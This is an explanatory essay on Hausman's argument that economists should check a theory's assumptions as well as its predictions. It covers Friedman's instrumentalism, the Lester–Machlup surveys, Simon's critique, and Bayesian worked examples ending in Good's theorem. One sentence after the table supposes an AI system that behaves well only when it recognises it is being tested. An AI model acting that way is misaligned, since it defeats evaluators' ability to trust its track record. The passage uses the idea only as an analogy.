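# Why Look Under the Hood? Hausman's Argument for Testing a Theory's Assumptions as Well as Its Predictions

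## What did Friedman say about unrealistic assumptions?

Economic theories usually start from general statements that are not quite true of the people and firms they describe. For example, they may assume that consumers have consistent preferences over everything they could buy, or that firms know how any change in price would affect their sales. Economists have argued since at least the nineteenth century about whether this is a defect. The American economist Milton Friedman made the best-known argument that it isn't in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), where he held that a theory should be judged by its predictions, however unrealistic its assumptions. In 1992 the philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that this is like judging a used car by a road test alone, when looking at the engine would also help the buyer predict how the car will run. People who study AI systems now face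 a similar choice between judging a system's aims only by its behaviour and also examining its internal workings.

### Assumptions and implications

The recurring example in the original dispute was the theory of how a firm decides how much to produce and how many people to hire. A theory here is a set of general statements together with everything that follows from them. Its *assumptions* are the general statements from which economists derive predictions. The main assumption in the theory of the firm is that firms maximise profit, meaning they choose whatever makes revenue exceed cost by the most. The theory's *implications* are what follows from its assumptions, including testable predictions.

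Suppose the first worker in a furniture workshop adds $200 a day to revenue, the second $150, the third $120, the fourth $95 and the fifth $70. This example makes a second assumption, that each worker adds less than the one before. At a wage of $90 a day, an owner who maximises profit hires four people, because the fourth brings in more than the wage and a fifth would bring in less. If the wage rises to $100, the fourth worker costs more than he or she brings in, so the owner keeps three. Together, the two assumptions imply that employment falls when wages rise and nothing else changes.

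The same reasoning works for output. If q is the quantity produced, R(q) the revenue and C(q) the cost, then profit is R(q) − C(q). Unless the firm does best at full capacity or by closing, profit peaks at a quantity where R′(q) = C′(q), so that one more unit would bring in what it costs to make. Economists call R′(q) marginal revenue and C′(q) marginal cost, and in the 1940s the whole approach was called marginalism.

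The *realism* of these assumptions is how close they come to being true of actual firms. Taken literally, they look unrealistic, since few owners keep a schedule of what each worker adds to revenue. An economist can ask owners whether they keep one, and can also check what happened to employment after wages rose. Friedman and his critics disagreed about whether asking owners tests the theory at all, or whether only checking employment does.

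### Friedman's thesis

For Friedman, the ultimate goal of a "positive" science, one that studies what is and not what ought to be, is a theory that yields correct and non-trivial predictions about "phenomena not yet observed". These predictions can be about the past. If a theory implies that something happened in 1906, a search of records that nobody has yet consulted would test it. Friedman judged a theory by its "predictive power for the class of phenomena which it is intended to 'explain'", and held that comparing its predictions with experience is "the only relevant test". He thought economists should reject a theory if its predictions fail often, or more often than a rival's, and should gain confidence in it as it survives more chances to fail. Where several theories fit the evidence equally well, he allowed simplicity and fruitfulness to guide the choice.

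Friedman called it "fundamentally wrong" to think that checking a theory's assumptions against reality gives a further test beyond checking its predictions. His first argument came from physics. The formula s = ½gt² gives the distance in feet that a body falls in t seconds, with g at about 32 feet per second per second. It holds exactly in a vacuum, where air pressure is zero. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, and nobody can tell from that number alone whether it is close enough to zero. It is close enough for a compact ball dropped from a roof, because the formula gives almost the right time, but for a feather the formula gives a wildly wrong time. The assumption is equally false in both cases, and only the success or failure of the prediction separates them. Friedman noted that physicists can work out some of the effects of air from a more general theory, but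 that the extra accuracy may not be worth the extra effort.

Friedman also argued that an important theory has to simplify. It explains a lot with a little and leaves out almost everything else, so he expected the most significant theories to have "wildly inaccurate" assumptions. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of the traders' eyes. He granted that no critic wants that. Critics want assumptions that are *more* realistic, with the important things put in. But he thought we can only tell that a firm's costs are important, and its manager's eye colour is not, by finding that predictions improve when the theory includes costs. Anyone who tries to test a theory's realism therefore ends up testing its predictions, and "the two supposedly independent tests thus reduce to one test".

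Friedman then used two analogies to explain his view of firms. Leaves grow more densely on the sunny side of a tree, as if each leaf were seeking as much sunlight as possible. Leaves don't seek anything, but the hypothesis still predicts the right density. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the mathematics of colliding balls, and an observer could predict the shots on that basis even if the player says he "just figures it out". Friedman argued that firms likewise behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products and pushed every activity to the point where marginal cost equals marginal revenue.

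Friedman gave two reasons for believing this, neither of which was that managers do the calculation. The first was a kind of natural selection. Whether habit, luck or something else drives a firm's behaviour, a firm that strays far from maximum profit tends to lose money and disappear. The second, which he thought more important, was that economists had long applied the hypothesis to particular problems without its implications being contradicted. He wanted the predictive record to decide the matter, so it is awkward that he also admitted this record is "extremely hard to document", because it is scattered through memoranda and articles about other things.

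The phrase "class of phenomena" matters because a theory can predict one class well and another badly. Friedman's example was the cigarette industry. He expected that an economist who treated cigarette makers as perfect competitors, firms too small to influence the market price, would get broadly correct predictions of how a permanent tax increase would affect retail prices. The same treatment would have failed under the price controls of the Second World War. Costs had presumably risen and prices could not, so perfect competitors would have cut production, but the real companies raised it substantially, apparently to protect their brands and market shares. On Friedman's view, the wartime failure shows where the theory works and where it doesn't, and is no reason to drop it for the tax question.

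### Lester's survey and Machlup's answer

Friedman had in mind several critics, economists who since the late 1930s had been asking businessmen how they made decisions and getting answers that did not match the theory. Mongin (1997), in *The Marginalist Controversy*, traces the quarrel to a 1939 study by two Oxford economists, Robert Hall and Charles Hitch, who questioned 38 firms. A high proportion said they set prices by estimating their average cost and adding a percentage. Hall and Hitch concluded that this rule of thumb would maximize profit only by accident.

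Around 1940, minimum-wage rules narrowed the gap between Northern and Southern pay in comparable American industries, in some cases by a third. This made Southern labour relatively more expensive, yet employment in those industries grew faster in the South. To investigate this puzzle, the American labour economist Richard Lester sent a questionnaire to Southern manufacturers and published the results in 1946. According to *La controverse sur l'entreprise (1940-1950) et la formation de l'« irréalisme méthodologique »* (Mongin 1986), Lester received 58 usable replies, 43 of which answered the most important question, about what the firm would do if the wage gap halved over the next three years. For these firms that meant a rise of about 11% in the average wage, and Lester asked them to weight several possible responses by percentage.

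The most common response was to make production more efficient through better organisation or incentives, which 35 of the 43 firms mentioned. Labour-saving equipment came next, followed by more sales effort and then changes in the price or quality of the product. Only four firms mentioned cutting output, which Lester regarded as the typical marginalist response and which came last of the five specific options.

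Lester thought the top answer was as damaging as the bottom one. If firms could become more efficient when wages rose, they had presumably been passing up profits beforehand, which a profit-maximising firm would not do. He also found that 42 of 53 firms said their profits were greatest at full capacity, and most reported that unit costs kept falling as they approached it. He argued that the managers of many plants cannot think in terms of adding or removing a little labour, because the equipment needs a work force of a given size. He wrote that all this raised "grave doubts" about marginal theory and its assumptions.

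Fritz Machlup, a leading specialist in the theory of the firm, replied the same year in *Marginal Analysis and Empirical Research* (1946). He concluded that none of the empirical tests had even shaken the theory. He distrusted questionnaires, which he thought produced unrepresentative samples and ambiguous answers. He also argued that the answers Lester got were compatible with marginalism. Cutting output is the obvious response only in the simplest textbook model, with perfect competition and a short time horizon. Other marginalist models, in which firms have some control over their prices, allow for price changes and extra sales effort. New machinery, higher prices and lower output all reduce employment, so when those answers are combined, reductions in employment dominate the replies.

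Mongin judges this part of the reply formally correct but incomplete, because Machlup never checked whether Lester's firms were in the market positions that the alternative models require. He also calls the surveys' samples too small and biased, so neither side ran the test that would have settled the empirical question.

Machlup's remaining reason, the one that lasted, was about method. He compared the firm to a driver overtaking a truck. A theorist would describe the manoeuvre using the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and the car's acceleration. A real driver sizes up the situation and goes, and nobody would think that this refutes the theorist. Looking back two decades later in *Theories of the Firm*, Machlup (1967) added that such a theory has a limited purpose. An economist could use it to predict that fog will slow traffic in general, but not how fast traffic will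 move or how fast a certain Mr X will drive. He thought it would be foolish to reject a model for failing to do something its makers never intended it to do.

Friedman turned this last reason into a general rule. He complained that both sides in the quarrel had concentrated on the "largely irrelevant question" of whether businessmen consult schedules of marginal cost and revenue, and had neglected whether the theory's implications fit experience. He considered asking businessmen to explain their decisions about on a par with testing theories of longevity by asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long.

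### Which predictions count?

Friedman's position is an unusual form of *instrumentalism*, the view that theories are tools for prediction and control, valued for their usefulness and not their truth. The way it differs from other forms determines whether the surveys matter in judging a theory.

A standard instrumentalist counts every observable prediction. Such a person may not care whether electrons exist, provided that the theory of electrons gives the right reading on every instrument, but will count any wrong reading against the theory. Unlike electrons, managers' methods can be observed directly, since an economist can ask about them, sit in on meetings or read the memos. And if a theory includes everything that follows from it, then it includes its own assumptions, because every statement follows from itself. Taken literally, "managers compare marginal cost with marginal revenue" is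 therefore one of the observable predictions of the theory of the firm. If a good survey finds that managers don't do this, the standard instrumentalist has to count that as a false prediction, even if they value usefulness over truth.

Friedman's narrower version counts only predictions about the phenomena that economists built the theory to explain. Hausman later called success at these predictions *narrow predictive success*. For the theory of the firm, these phenomena include market prices, output and employment. They don't include managers' thoughts, so a false prediction about what managers think doesn't count against the theory, just as leaves' ignorance of optics doesn't count against the hypothesis about leaves. Friedman allowed that assumptions can sometimes supply indirect evidence about a theory, but for him the decisive test was always whether the theory works for the phenomena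 it was built to explain.

The obvious worry is that defenders of a theory can choose the class of phenomena it is meant to explain to suit themselves. Mongin quotes Machlup's 1946 reply, which conceded that many American firms had been so patriotic during the war that they produced far beyond the point of highest profit. The theory failed here on output, which it would seem meant to explain. This didn't trouble Machlup, who held that marginal analysis is meant to explain how firms respond to *changes* in conditions, not everything they do. He may be right, but a restriction that economists introduce after a failure protects the theory in a way that one announced beforehand does not. Mongin concludes that in this controversy the doctrine of unrealistic assumptions worked as an ad hoc defence.

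Even the narrow version is not enough to dismiss everything Lester found. He mainly asked how firms would respond to higher wages, which is the sort of change Machlup said the theory was for. Mongin points out that Machlup's appeal to method had little force against that part of the work. To dismiss the managers' answers, a defender needs the separate argument that what managers say they would do is poor evidence of what they will do. That is an objection to questionnaires, and a better study could meet it. The actual rise in Southern employment is, on anyone's reading, among the phenomena the theory is meant to predict, but a single episode in which much else may have changed proves little.

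Only narrow instrumentalism can rule out the evidence about how managers reason. Suppose Lester had used a large random sample, placed an observer at every meeting, and established beyond doubt that no manager ever weighs marginal cost against marginal revenue. The complaint about questionnaires would no longer apply. A standard instrumentalist would have to count this as a failed prediction, but Friedman could still reply that the prediction was about the wrong thing.

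## What exactly is Hausman's argument?

Hausman accepted Friedman's choice of which predictions matter, but argued that evidence about how managers reason could still bear on the theory. He made this case in a four-page essay, *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992). He began with the fact that Friedman's essay still influenced economists, even though philosophers of economics had mostly criticised it. Hausman thought the critics had missed an argument that economists found persuasive. He wanted to state that argument and find out what was wrong with it, and said he was not trying to give the best reading of everything Friedman wrote.

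### Two arguments of the same form

Friedman didn't set out his reasoning in numbered steps. Hausman's reconstruction comes to this:

1. A good hypothesis makes correct and informative predictions about the phenomena that economists built it to explain.
2. So the only test of a good hypothesis is whether it makes correct and informative predictions about those phenomena.
3. So nothing else about a hypothesis, including how realistic its assumptions are, is relevant to judging it scientifically.

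He then put a used car in place of the hypothesis:

1. A good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably.
2. So the only test of a good used car is whether it drives safely, economically and comfortably.
3. So nothing that a buyer finds by opening the hood and checking the parts is relevant to judging the car.

In a footnote Hausman invited anyone who accepts this conclusion to get in touch, since he had some old cars to sell.

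Both arguments start from a claim about what makes a thing good. Hausman called the claim about cars oversimplified, but a sensible buyer could hold it. The last step also follows from the one before, because if driving is the only test of a car, checking for worn brake pads can't be another. The mistake is in the step from the opening claim to the claim about tests. The opening claim gives a criterion for a good car or hypothesis, but the claim about tests concerns evidence, which is anything that helps someone find out whether a particular car or hypothesis meets that criterion. A landlord may want nothing from a tenant except rent on time, but will still ask to see payslips because they help to predict whether the rent will arrive.

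The slip is easy to miss because "test" can mean either the standard a hypothesis must meet or the evidence that it meets it. If "the only test of a good hypothesis is whether it predicts well" means that a good hypothesis is simply one that predicts well, it repeats the opening claim and doesn't imply that economists can ignore assumptions. If it means that the predictions economists have already checked are the only evidence of how well the hypothesis predicts, then assumptions are irrelevant, but the opening claim gives no reason to believe that claim about evidence.

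Hausman used the car as a counterexample to a form of argument. If an argument is valid because of its form, no argument of the same form can have a true premise and a false conclusion. The argument about the car has an acceptable premise and an absurd conclusion, so the form is invalid. So it isn't enough for a defender of Friedman to reply that theories aren't much like cars. The defender needs an extra premise, true of economic theories but not of cars, that leads from "only predictions matter" to "only past predictions are evidence".

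One candidate is that a theory's assumptions can't be inspected directly. Machlup sometimes argued this, comparing an economic concept with the neutrino, which physicists know only through its effects. Hausman (1998), in *Problems with Realism in Economics*, replied that economics mostly deals with beliefs and preferences, which have been part of common sense for millennia. Anyone who doubts that economists can know what managers want should also doubt that a mother can know her son prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. If he is right, economists can get the sort of evidence Lester wanted, even if his survey was a poor way to get it.

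The counterexample shows only that Friedman's conclusion doesn't follow from his view of the goal, and the conclusion could still be true. To show that checking assumptions helps, Hausman had to explain why looking at the engine helps a buyer and show that the same explanation applies to theories.

### A road test is only a sample

A buyer cares about how the car will run for years, but a road test lasts perhaps half an hour. Hausman wrote that if the buyer could easily check all of the car's future performance, there would be no point in opening the hood, because the buyer would already know everything that matters to them. Nobody can do that, so a mechanic who finds a worn timing belt can tell the buyer something the road test did not reveal.

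Economists likewise consult a theory to find out what will happen in cases where they don't already know. If they had a complete record of its performance, they would no longer need it, so the record is incomplete whenever the theory is worth consulting. Friedman came close to this point when he wrote that economists may have to judge a hypothesis before any satisfactory test of it exists, using whatever inadequate evidence they have. Citing the historian of economics Daniel Hammond, Hausman reports that this passage echoed criticisms that the economists George Stigler and Arthur Burns had made of an earlier draft.

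In his 1998 paper, Hausman illustrated the point with a computer program that does calculations. All that matters about the program is whether its answers are right, so someone who could check every possible calculation would have no reason to study how it works. But nobody can check them all, and studying the program's method may give a user more reason to trust it or may show that it will make mistakes of a specific kind.

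A program that counts the days between two dates and treats every year divisible by four as a leap year will be right for any two dates from 1901 to 2099. A tester could try all of these pairs, more than 2.6 billion, without finding an error. But 2100 will not be a leap year, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A programmer who knows this and reads the relevant line of code will see the fault at once, and will also know that a count from January to March 2100 will come out one day too high. The programmer needs to know the calendar to see this, and Hausman likewise asked for a sensible mechanic, who can judge how well the parts will do their jobs and doesn't just report that they are used and imperfect.

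Hausman singled out two situations in which inspecting a theory's assumptions matters most, and one is when the theory is put to a new use. Friedman's cigarette makers illustrate this. Suppose an economist in 1940 had a long record of correct predictions about tobacco taxes, all made by treating the companies as perfect competitors. Nothing in that record would have shown that the same treatment would fail under wartime price controls. But by checking the assumption, the economist could have learned that the companies were large and had brands to protect, and so might not let rivals take their customers just because sales had become unprofitable for a while. This wouldn't have proved that output would rise, but it would have been a reason not to rely on the record.

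The other situation is a breakdown. A driver whose car won't start knows that something is wrong but can't find out what by turning the key again. When a theory predicts badly, economists have to decide which part to change, and the failure alone doesn't show them which, because the prediction depended on several assumptions together. Suppose the furniture workshop doesn't cut its staff when wages rise. Perhaps the owner isn't maximising profit, or perhaps each extra worker adds at least as much as the one before. An economist can find out which by asking the owner and measuring what each worker adds.

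Friedman partly agreed about breakdowns. In a footnote he allowed that questionnaires may be extremely valuable for suggesting new hypotheses when results differ from predictions, though he thought them almost useless for testing a hypothesis. Hausman called this "inconsistent good sense", and the two uses are hard to separate. If interviews show that a prediction failed because firms set prices by adding a percentage to average cost, an economist has a lead for a new theory, but also a reason to expect the old theory to fail wherever else firms set prices that way. The interviews have then changed the economist's assessment of the old theory before anyone has tested another of its predictions.

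### What Hausman conceded

Hausman would have disputed Friedman's narrow view of the goal of economics, but he accepted it for the sake of argument. This strengthens his conclusion, because even an economist who wants only correct predictions of prices and output, not truth or explanation, has reason to check assumptions to help get those predictions right.

He also agreed that some false assumptions are harmless, just as a broken air conditioner hardly matters to someone who will drive the car in Alaska. His economic example was the assumption that goods are infinitely divisible, meaning that people can trade them in quantities as small as they like. This is false of wheat, which comes in grains, but the error doesn't affect predictions about the wheat market.

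An assumption that is harmless in one use of a theory can matter in another. The rule that firms produce where marginal revenue equals marginal cost assumes that output and labour can vary smoothly. Suppose the furniture workshop can hire only whole workers. The third worker adds $120 a day to revenue, so an owner who employs three people at $100 a day keeps all three at $115. If labour were perfectly divisible, the theory would predict at least a small cut. Across thousands of workshops this may not matter, because a few will always be about to let somebody go, and total employment can still fall fairly smoothly. So the assumption may be harmless when an economist studies a whole industry but not a single plant. Lester pointed to this sort of fault when he complained that equipment in many plants needs a work force of a given size.

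Hausman saw a grain of truth in Friedman's position, but it is no reason to ignore assumptions. Someone can decide that a car's broken air conditioner doesn't matter only after discovering the fault and knowing that the car is going to Alaska.

He added three qualifications. One is that the more anyone knows about performance, the less important it is to examine the parts separately. If a friend's old Mustang has run without trouble for seven years, inspecting it matters less than inspecting a car the buyer has driven only once. Hausman thought examining the parts was still sensible after a breakdown or before a new use. How fast the value of inspection falls depends on probabilities, which he didn't try to estimate.

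Theories also don't wear out as cars do, so their past success might seem a safer guide. Hausman replied that this difference helps little when scientists don't yet know the fundamental laws of their subject, or the limits within which their generalisations hold. An unchanged generalisation can still fail because conditions have changed, as happened with cigarettes in wartime.

The remaining qualification came from the Finnish economist Erkki Koskela, who pointed out that a road test is easier to interpret than an econometric study, a statistical analysis of economic data. A driver can hear the gearbox grinding, but an economist who sees Southern employment rise after a wage increase can't easily tell what would have happened without the increase. Hausman concluded that economists have even more reason to look under the hood. But this follows only if evidence about assumptions is easier to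 interpret than evidence about outcomes, and Machlup thought that answers to questionnaires were hard to interpret too. Where he was right, the difficulty of testing predictions is no reason to trust surveys more.

### When is an assumption near enough to true?

Hausman dealt only briefly with Friedman's claim that testing assumptions amounts to testing predictions. He agreed that assumptions can be false as long as they are adequate approximations for a particular purpose. But he held that "wide" predictive success, rather than narrow, is the basis for judging whether they are adequate. Wide success includes predictions that Friedman set aside as irrelevant, such as what managers will say when asked.

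Hausman's argument treats a theory's wider predictions as evidence of its success, not as the criterion for it, so it differs from the standard instrumentalism that Friedman had rejected, despite looking similar at first. A standard instrumentalist counts a false prediction about managers' thoughts as a defect in itself. In Hausman's argument, the false prediction matters only as far as it gives a reason to expect wrong predictions about prices and output. An economist can want narrow success and use wide evidence to estimate it, just as a buyer who cares only about how a car drives can check the oil.

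Even on this reading, Hausman's answer is incomplete, because wide success can't determine on its own whether an assumption is good enough for a purpose. Every survey might show that managers don't compare marginal cost with marginal revenue, yet assuming that they do could still be harmless if competition removes the firms that fail to maximize profit, as Friedman supposed. An economist also needs some account of how the false assumption affects the predictions of interest, just as a mechanic knows how a worn timing belt affects an engine.

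Physicists can use a theory of air resistance to predict when the formula in Friedman's example of falling bodies will work. Besides the air pressure, they know from experiments on other objects how air resistance depends on an object's size and speed. A table-tennis ball and a solid steel ball of the same size, dropped from a 60-foot roof, would each land at about 62 feet per second if there were no air. Anyone who weighs and measures them can work out that in air the table-tennis ball will stop gaining speed at about 30 feet per second, while the steel ball could reach well over 200 if it fell far enough. So the physicist knows before dropping either ball that the formula will work for the steel one and fail for the other. The evidence does come from successful predictions, as Friedman would insist, but they are predictions about different objects, so his two tests, of a theory's assumptions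 and of its predictions, don't reduce to one. The example doesn't show how often economists have anything as good as the theory of air resistance.

Three decades earlier, Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, had suggested a general link between assumptions and predictions in *Testability and Approximation* (1963), a comment on Friedman's method for a meeting of the American Economic Association. According to his "principle of continuity of approximation", if real conditions are close enough to a theory's assumptions, the theory's conclusions will be approximately correct. Simon regarded false assumptions as a necessary evil, because scientists can calculate only so much. He also complained that the usual statistical tests assess whether a gap between theory and observation could be due to chance, when scientists mostly need to know whether the gap is too big to tolerate.

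Simon's principle is reasonable for many theories, but it can't be taken for granted. Suppose somebody assumes that a pencil standing on its point is perfectly balanced, when it is slightly off balance. The assumption is nearly true, but it leads them to predict that the pencil will stay upright, and the pencil falls over. An economist who relies on a nearly true assumption needs some reason to think that its small error won't make the theory's predictions badly wrong.

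### Simon on what economists can observe

Simon also attacked the idea, accepted by most of Friedman's critics, that economists can observe whether the theory's predictions are true but not whether its assumptions are. He split the theory of the firm into three claims. The first is that businessmen want to maximise profit, and the second is that they can and do make the calculations that tell them how. The third is that market prices and quantities settle at the levels that maximise firms' profits. On Friedman's view, the first two can be false as long as the third is true.

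Simon thought the critics had this the wrong way round. Nobody had ever observed whether firms are at the position of greatest profit, and he couldn't imagine how anyone would, because an economist is no better able than the firm to find that position. But there was a good deal of evidence about businessmen, and most of it went against the claim that they make the calculations. He thought Friedman's appeal to natural selection failed for the same reason, since an economist who can't identify the profit-maximisers can't check whether they are the ones who survive.

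If Simon was right, Hausman conceded too much by assuming that theories get at least a short road test. On Simon's account, nobody has road-tested the claim about markets at all, so any support for it has to come from true claims about businessmen and about how their actions combine in a market. Simon wanted economists to find out how businessmen really decide and to rebuild the theory of markets on the results.

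His objection works against the claim about markets as he worded it, but economists usually test predictions about changes, such as whether cigarette prices rose after a tax or employment fell after a wage increase. They can check these without knowing a firm's best position. Friedman and Machlup had predictions of this kind in mind.

Such predictions can be observed, but they can be weak tests, because rival theories often predict the same direction of change. Hall and Hitch's firms, which said they added a percentage to average cost, would also raise their prices after a tax on each packet of cigarettes. A price rise is therefore little evidence that firms maximise profit instead of following this rule of thumb. The two theories give different predictions for a fixed annual licence fee. The fee leaves marginal cost unchanged, so a profit-maximising firm that stays in business has no reason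 to change its price in the short run, but a firm that adds a percentage to its average total cost will charge more. An economist who has seen only taxes on each packet would do well to find out how the firms set their prices before predicting the effect of a licence fee. This is an example of what Hausman calls a new use of a theory, and the problem arises even though every earlier prediction was correct.

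### The 2023 edition

Hausman's main book on economic method first appeared in the same year as the essay, and the second edition, published in 2023, keeps his reading of Friedman. Its chapter on Friedman and his contemporaries has a section called "Friedman's Narrow Instrumentalism", and its appendix, *An Introduction to Philosophy of Science*, also calls Friedman's instrumentalism narrow. The index lists Koskela within the section on Friedman, so the book also appears to keep the point about economic tests that are hard to interpret.

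Hausman's book as a whole makes a stronger claim than his essay, which concluded that the realism of a theory's assumptions is relevant evidence, alongside the theory's record. In the introduction to *The Inexact and Separate Science of Economics* (2023), he writes that confidence in the implications of economics comes mainly from confidence in its basic axioms, and less from testing the models built on them. A failed prediction calls for a different model but rarely for different axioms. In the summary of *Methodological Revolution*, the chapter that criticises Friedman, he adds that the economists who wanted to judge models by their implications rarely did so.

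On this view, economists rely more on their axioms than on the record of their models' predictions. The used-car argument does not show that they should, because a buyer can learn something from the engine without trusting it more than the road test. Whether the axioms of economics deserve more confidence than the models' record depends on how good the evidence for the axioms is, and Simon thought the evidence about businessmen's calculations was mostly unfavourable.

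## How much can inspection add to a good track record?

Hausman argued that inspecting a car's engine and road-testing the car both give a buyer evidence, but he didn't say how to weigh one against the other. Probability theory provides a way to do this, and it shows that a mechanic's report can be anywhere from useless to more useful than a long road test, depending on the numbers.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

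People use Bayes' rule to revise a probability when they get new evidence, and the rule is simplest when they work in odds. If a car has a 20% chance of a hidden fault, the odds of a fault are 20 to 80, or 0.25. To take account of some evidence, the buyer multiplies these odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the car is faulty than if it is sound:

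odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if faulty) / P(evidence if sound)

A ratio above 1 raises the probability of a fault, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. Dividing the final odds by one plus those odds converts them to a probability.

Suppose a car has a 20% chance of a hidden fault. On the roads where the buyer tests it, a sound car fails on 1% of trips and a faulty one on 5%. One clean trip has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, so it barely changes the odds of a fault. Twenty clean trips have a ratio of 0.96^20, or about 0.44. They lower the odds from 0.25 to 0.11, and the chance of a fault from 20% to about 10%.

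The buyer then calls in a mechanic who catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound cars. A clean report is therefore nine times as likely for a sound car as for a faulty one, and it lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 1%. The buyer would need about 53 more clean trips to learn as much.

A bad report has a ratio of 9 and raises the chance of a fault to only about 50%, even though the mechanic is good, because most cars with this record are sound. Out of 1,000 cars like this one that have each made twenty clean trips, about 99 are faulty and 901 are sound. The mechanic flags 89 of the faulty ones and 90 of the sound ones, so a flagged car is about as likely to be sound as faulty.

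Multiplying the ratios assumes that, for a car in a given condition, the result of one trip doesn't affect the chances on the next. Twenty trips down the same road in the same week of good weather are weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. Likewise, if an economist correctly predicts the effect of the same cigarette tax in twenty similar states in the same year, the evidence may be closer to that from one success than from twenty independent ones.

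Now suppose the buyer wants the car for mountain roads, where a sound car still fails on 1% of trips but a faulty one fails on half. If p is the chance that the car is faulty, the risk of failure on the next mountain trip is 0.01 + 0.49p. This is 5.8% before the inspection, 1.6% after a clean report and 25% after a bad one. Even after twenty clean trips, the mechanic can help the buyer tell whether the risk is tolerable or alarming.

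### When does the record make inspection redundant?

Once a buyer knows a car's record, a mechanic's report is worthless as evidence exactly when it doesn't change the probability of any future failure. The record then *screens off* the report from the car's future performance. Roche and Sober used the same idea in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant* (2013). They argued that the fact that a hypothesis would explain an observation is not further evidence for the hypothesis, because the observation screens that fact off. In the notation of a later paper by Roche and Sober, O screens off E from H when Pr(H | O & E) = Pr(H | O). Here H would be "the car will fail on its next mountain trip", O the record and E the mechanic's report. An inspection is worthless if the equation holds for every report the mechanic might give.

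In the car example, inspection can add nothing to the track record if the record already settles whether the car is faulty, or if the mechanic is as likely to report a fault in a sound car as in a faulty one. It can also add nothing if the fault makes no difference where the buyer is going, like Hausman's broken air conditioner in Alaska.

Friedman's thesis therefore needs a claim about screening off, namely that once economists know how well a theory has predicted, learning how realistic its assumptions are never changes the probability that it will predict well next time. This claim would supply the premise missing from the argument Hausman criticised. It may be true of some theories, but it is a claim about probabilities, and someone who cares only about predictions could still think it false.

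If the buyer has made 200 clean trips instead of twenty, the likelihood ratio falls to about 0.00026, and the chance of a fault falls below 0.01%. Even a bad report would raise the risk on a mountain trip only from 1.00% to 1.03%. Strictly speaking, the record doesn't screen off the report, but the difference is too small to matter. This is why, as Hausman remarks, inspection matters less when a car has a long record.

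A new use doesn't always call for an inspection. Suppose the buyer has never driven the car up a mountain, but any fault that causes failures on mountain roads also causes some on ordinary roads. Such a fault would almost certainly have caused a failure during the buyer's 200 trips on ordinary roads.

If the fault shows only on mountain roads, however, a faulty car fails on 1% of trips on ordinary roads, just as a sound one does. Each clean trip on ordinary roads then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the chance of a fault stays at 20% however many of these trips the buyer makes.

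| Record on ordinary roads | Chance of a fault | Mountain risk without inspection | Mountain risk after a clean report | Mountain risk after a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 clean trips | 10% | 5.8% | 1.6% | 25% |
| 200 clean trips | 0.007% | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.03% |
| Any number of clean trips, if the fault shows only on mountain roads | 20% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 35% |

The length of a track record therefore matters less than whether a fault that will cause trouble later would already have shown up in it. For example, a hundred correct predictions about per-packet cigarette taxes would barely help an economist tell whether firms maximise profit or add a percentage to average cost. An AI system that behaved well only when it recognised that it was being tested would raise the same problem.

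A buyer with 200 clean trips can't tell from the trips alone whether the second or the third row of the table applies. To find out, the buyer has to know something about how cars fail, for example that worn brakes may work for short stops in town but overheat on a long descent. So the buyer may need some knowledge of the parts to judge whether the record has made an inspection unnecessary.

The buyer could also drive the car up a mountain. A faulty car gets through four mountain trips only about 6% of the time, so four trips without trouble would be better evidence than a clean report from the mechanic. Friedman's preference for testing performance makes sense where people can test a car or a theory easily and safely in the conditions they care about. Inspection is better when a failed test would be a disaster, or when those conditions don't exist yet, as with a policy that no government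 has tried.

### Is free evidence always worth having?

A buyer may also care whether a report would change what they do. Suppose a breakdown in the mountains would cost $2,000, and the buyer could take a train for $200 instead. After twenty clean trips, the expected cost of driving is 5.8% of $2,000, or about $117, so a buyer who skips the inspection drives. A buyer who gets a clean report also drives, at an expected cost of $32. After a bad report, the expected cost of driving would be about $507, so the buyer takes the train. Clean reports come up 82% of the time, so the average cost with an inspection is about $62. The buyer should therefore be willing to pay up to $55 for the inspection.

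After 200 clean trips, the inspection is worth nothing, because the buyer would drive no matter what the mechanic reported. If the fault shows only on mountain roads, the inspection is worth about $114, because it usually lets the buyer drive when they would otherwise always take the train.

The inspection never has a negative value in these cases, before the mechanic's fee. The British statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that this holds generally. Anyone who updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best option can expect to do at least as well by looking at free evidence first as by choosing straight away. Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, according to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024). Someone betting on a horse can work out its chances from the jockey alone or from everything they know.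 Each answer may be correct relative to the evidence behind it, so Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the second. Good replied that bets based on more evidence have at least as high an expected payoff. Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar proof in the 1920s without publishing it, and Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

The proof is short. Let P(e) be the probability that an inspection gives result e, and EU(a | e) the expected value of action a after that result. Someone who chooses without looking has to pick one action for every case, so the most they can expect is:

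the maximum over a of Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

where the sum runs over the possible results. Someone who looks first can choose a different action for each result, and expects:

Σ P(e) × (the maximum over a of EU(a | e))

The second amount can't be smaller, because a person who looks can still take the same action whatever they find. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government trying to maximize total income. It can't do worse by giving each state the tax system that is best for that state than by imposing one system on the whole country. The two amounts are equal when the same action is best after every possible result, as it is after 200 clean trips.

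Good's theorem has conditions, and some of them fail in practice. Looking must be free, which means that it costs no money, takes no time and uses up no other opportunity. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge* (1990), points out that looking must also leave its object unchanged. He recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. Similarly, a mechanic who takes an engine apart may put it back together in worse condition, and an economist who asks managers about marginal cost may set them thinking about it for the first time. Knowledge can also spoil a good thing directly. In an example that Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021), adapts from other philosophers, a reader who wants the suspense of a crime novel has a good reason not to find out who the villain is.

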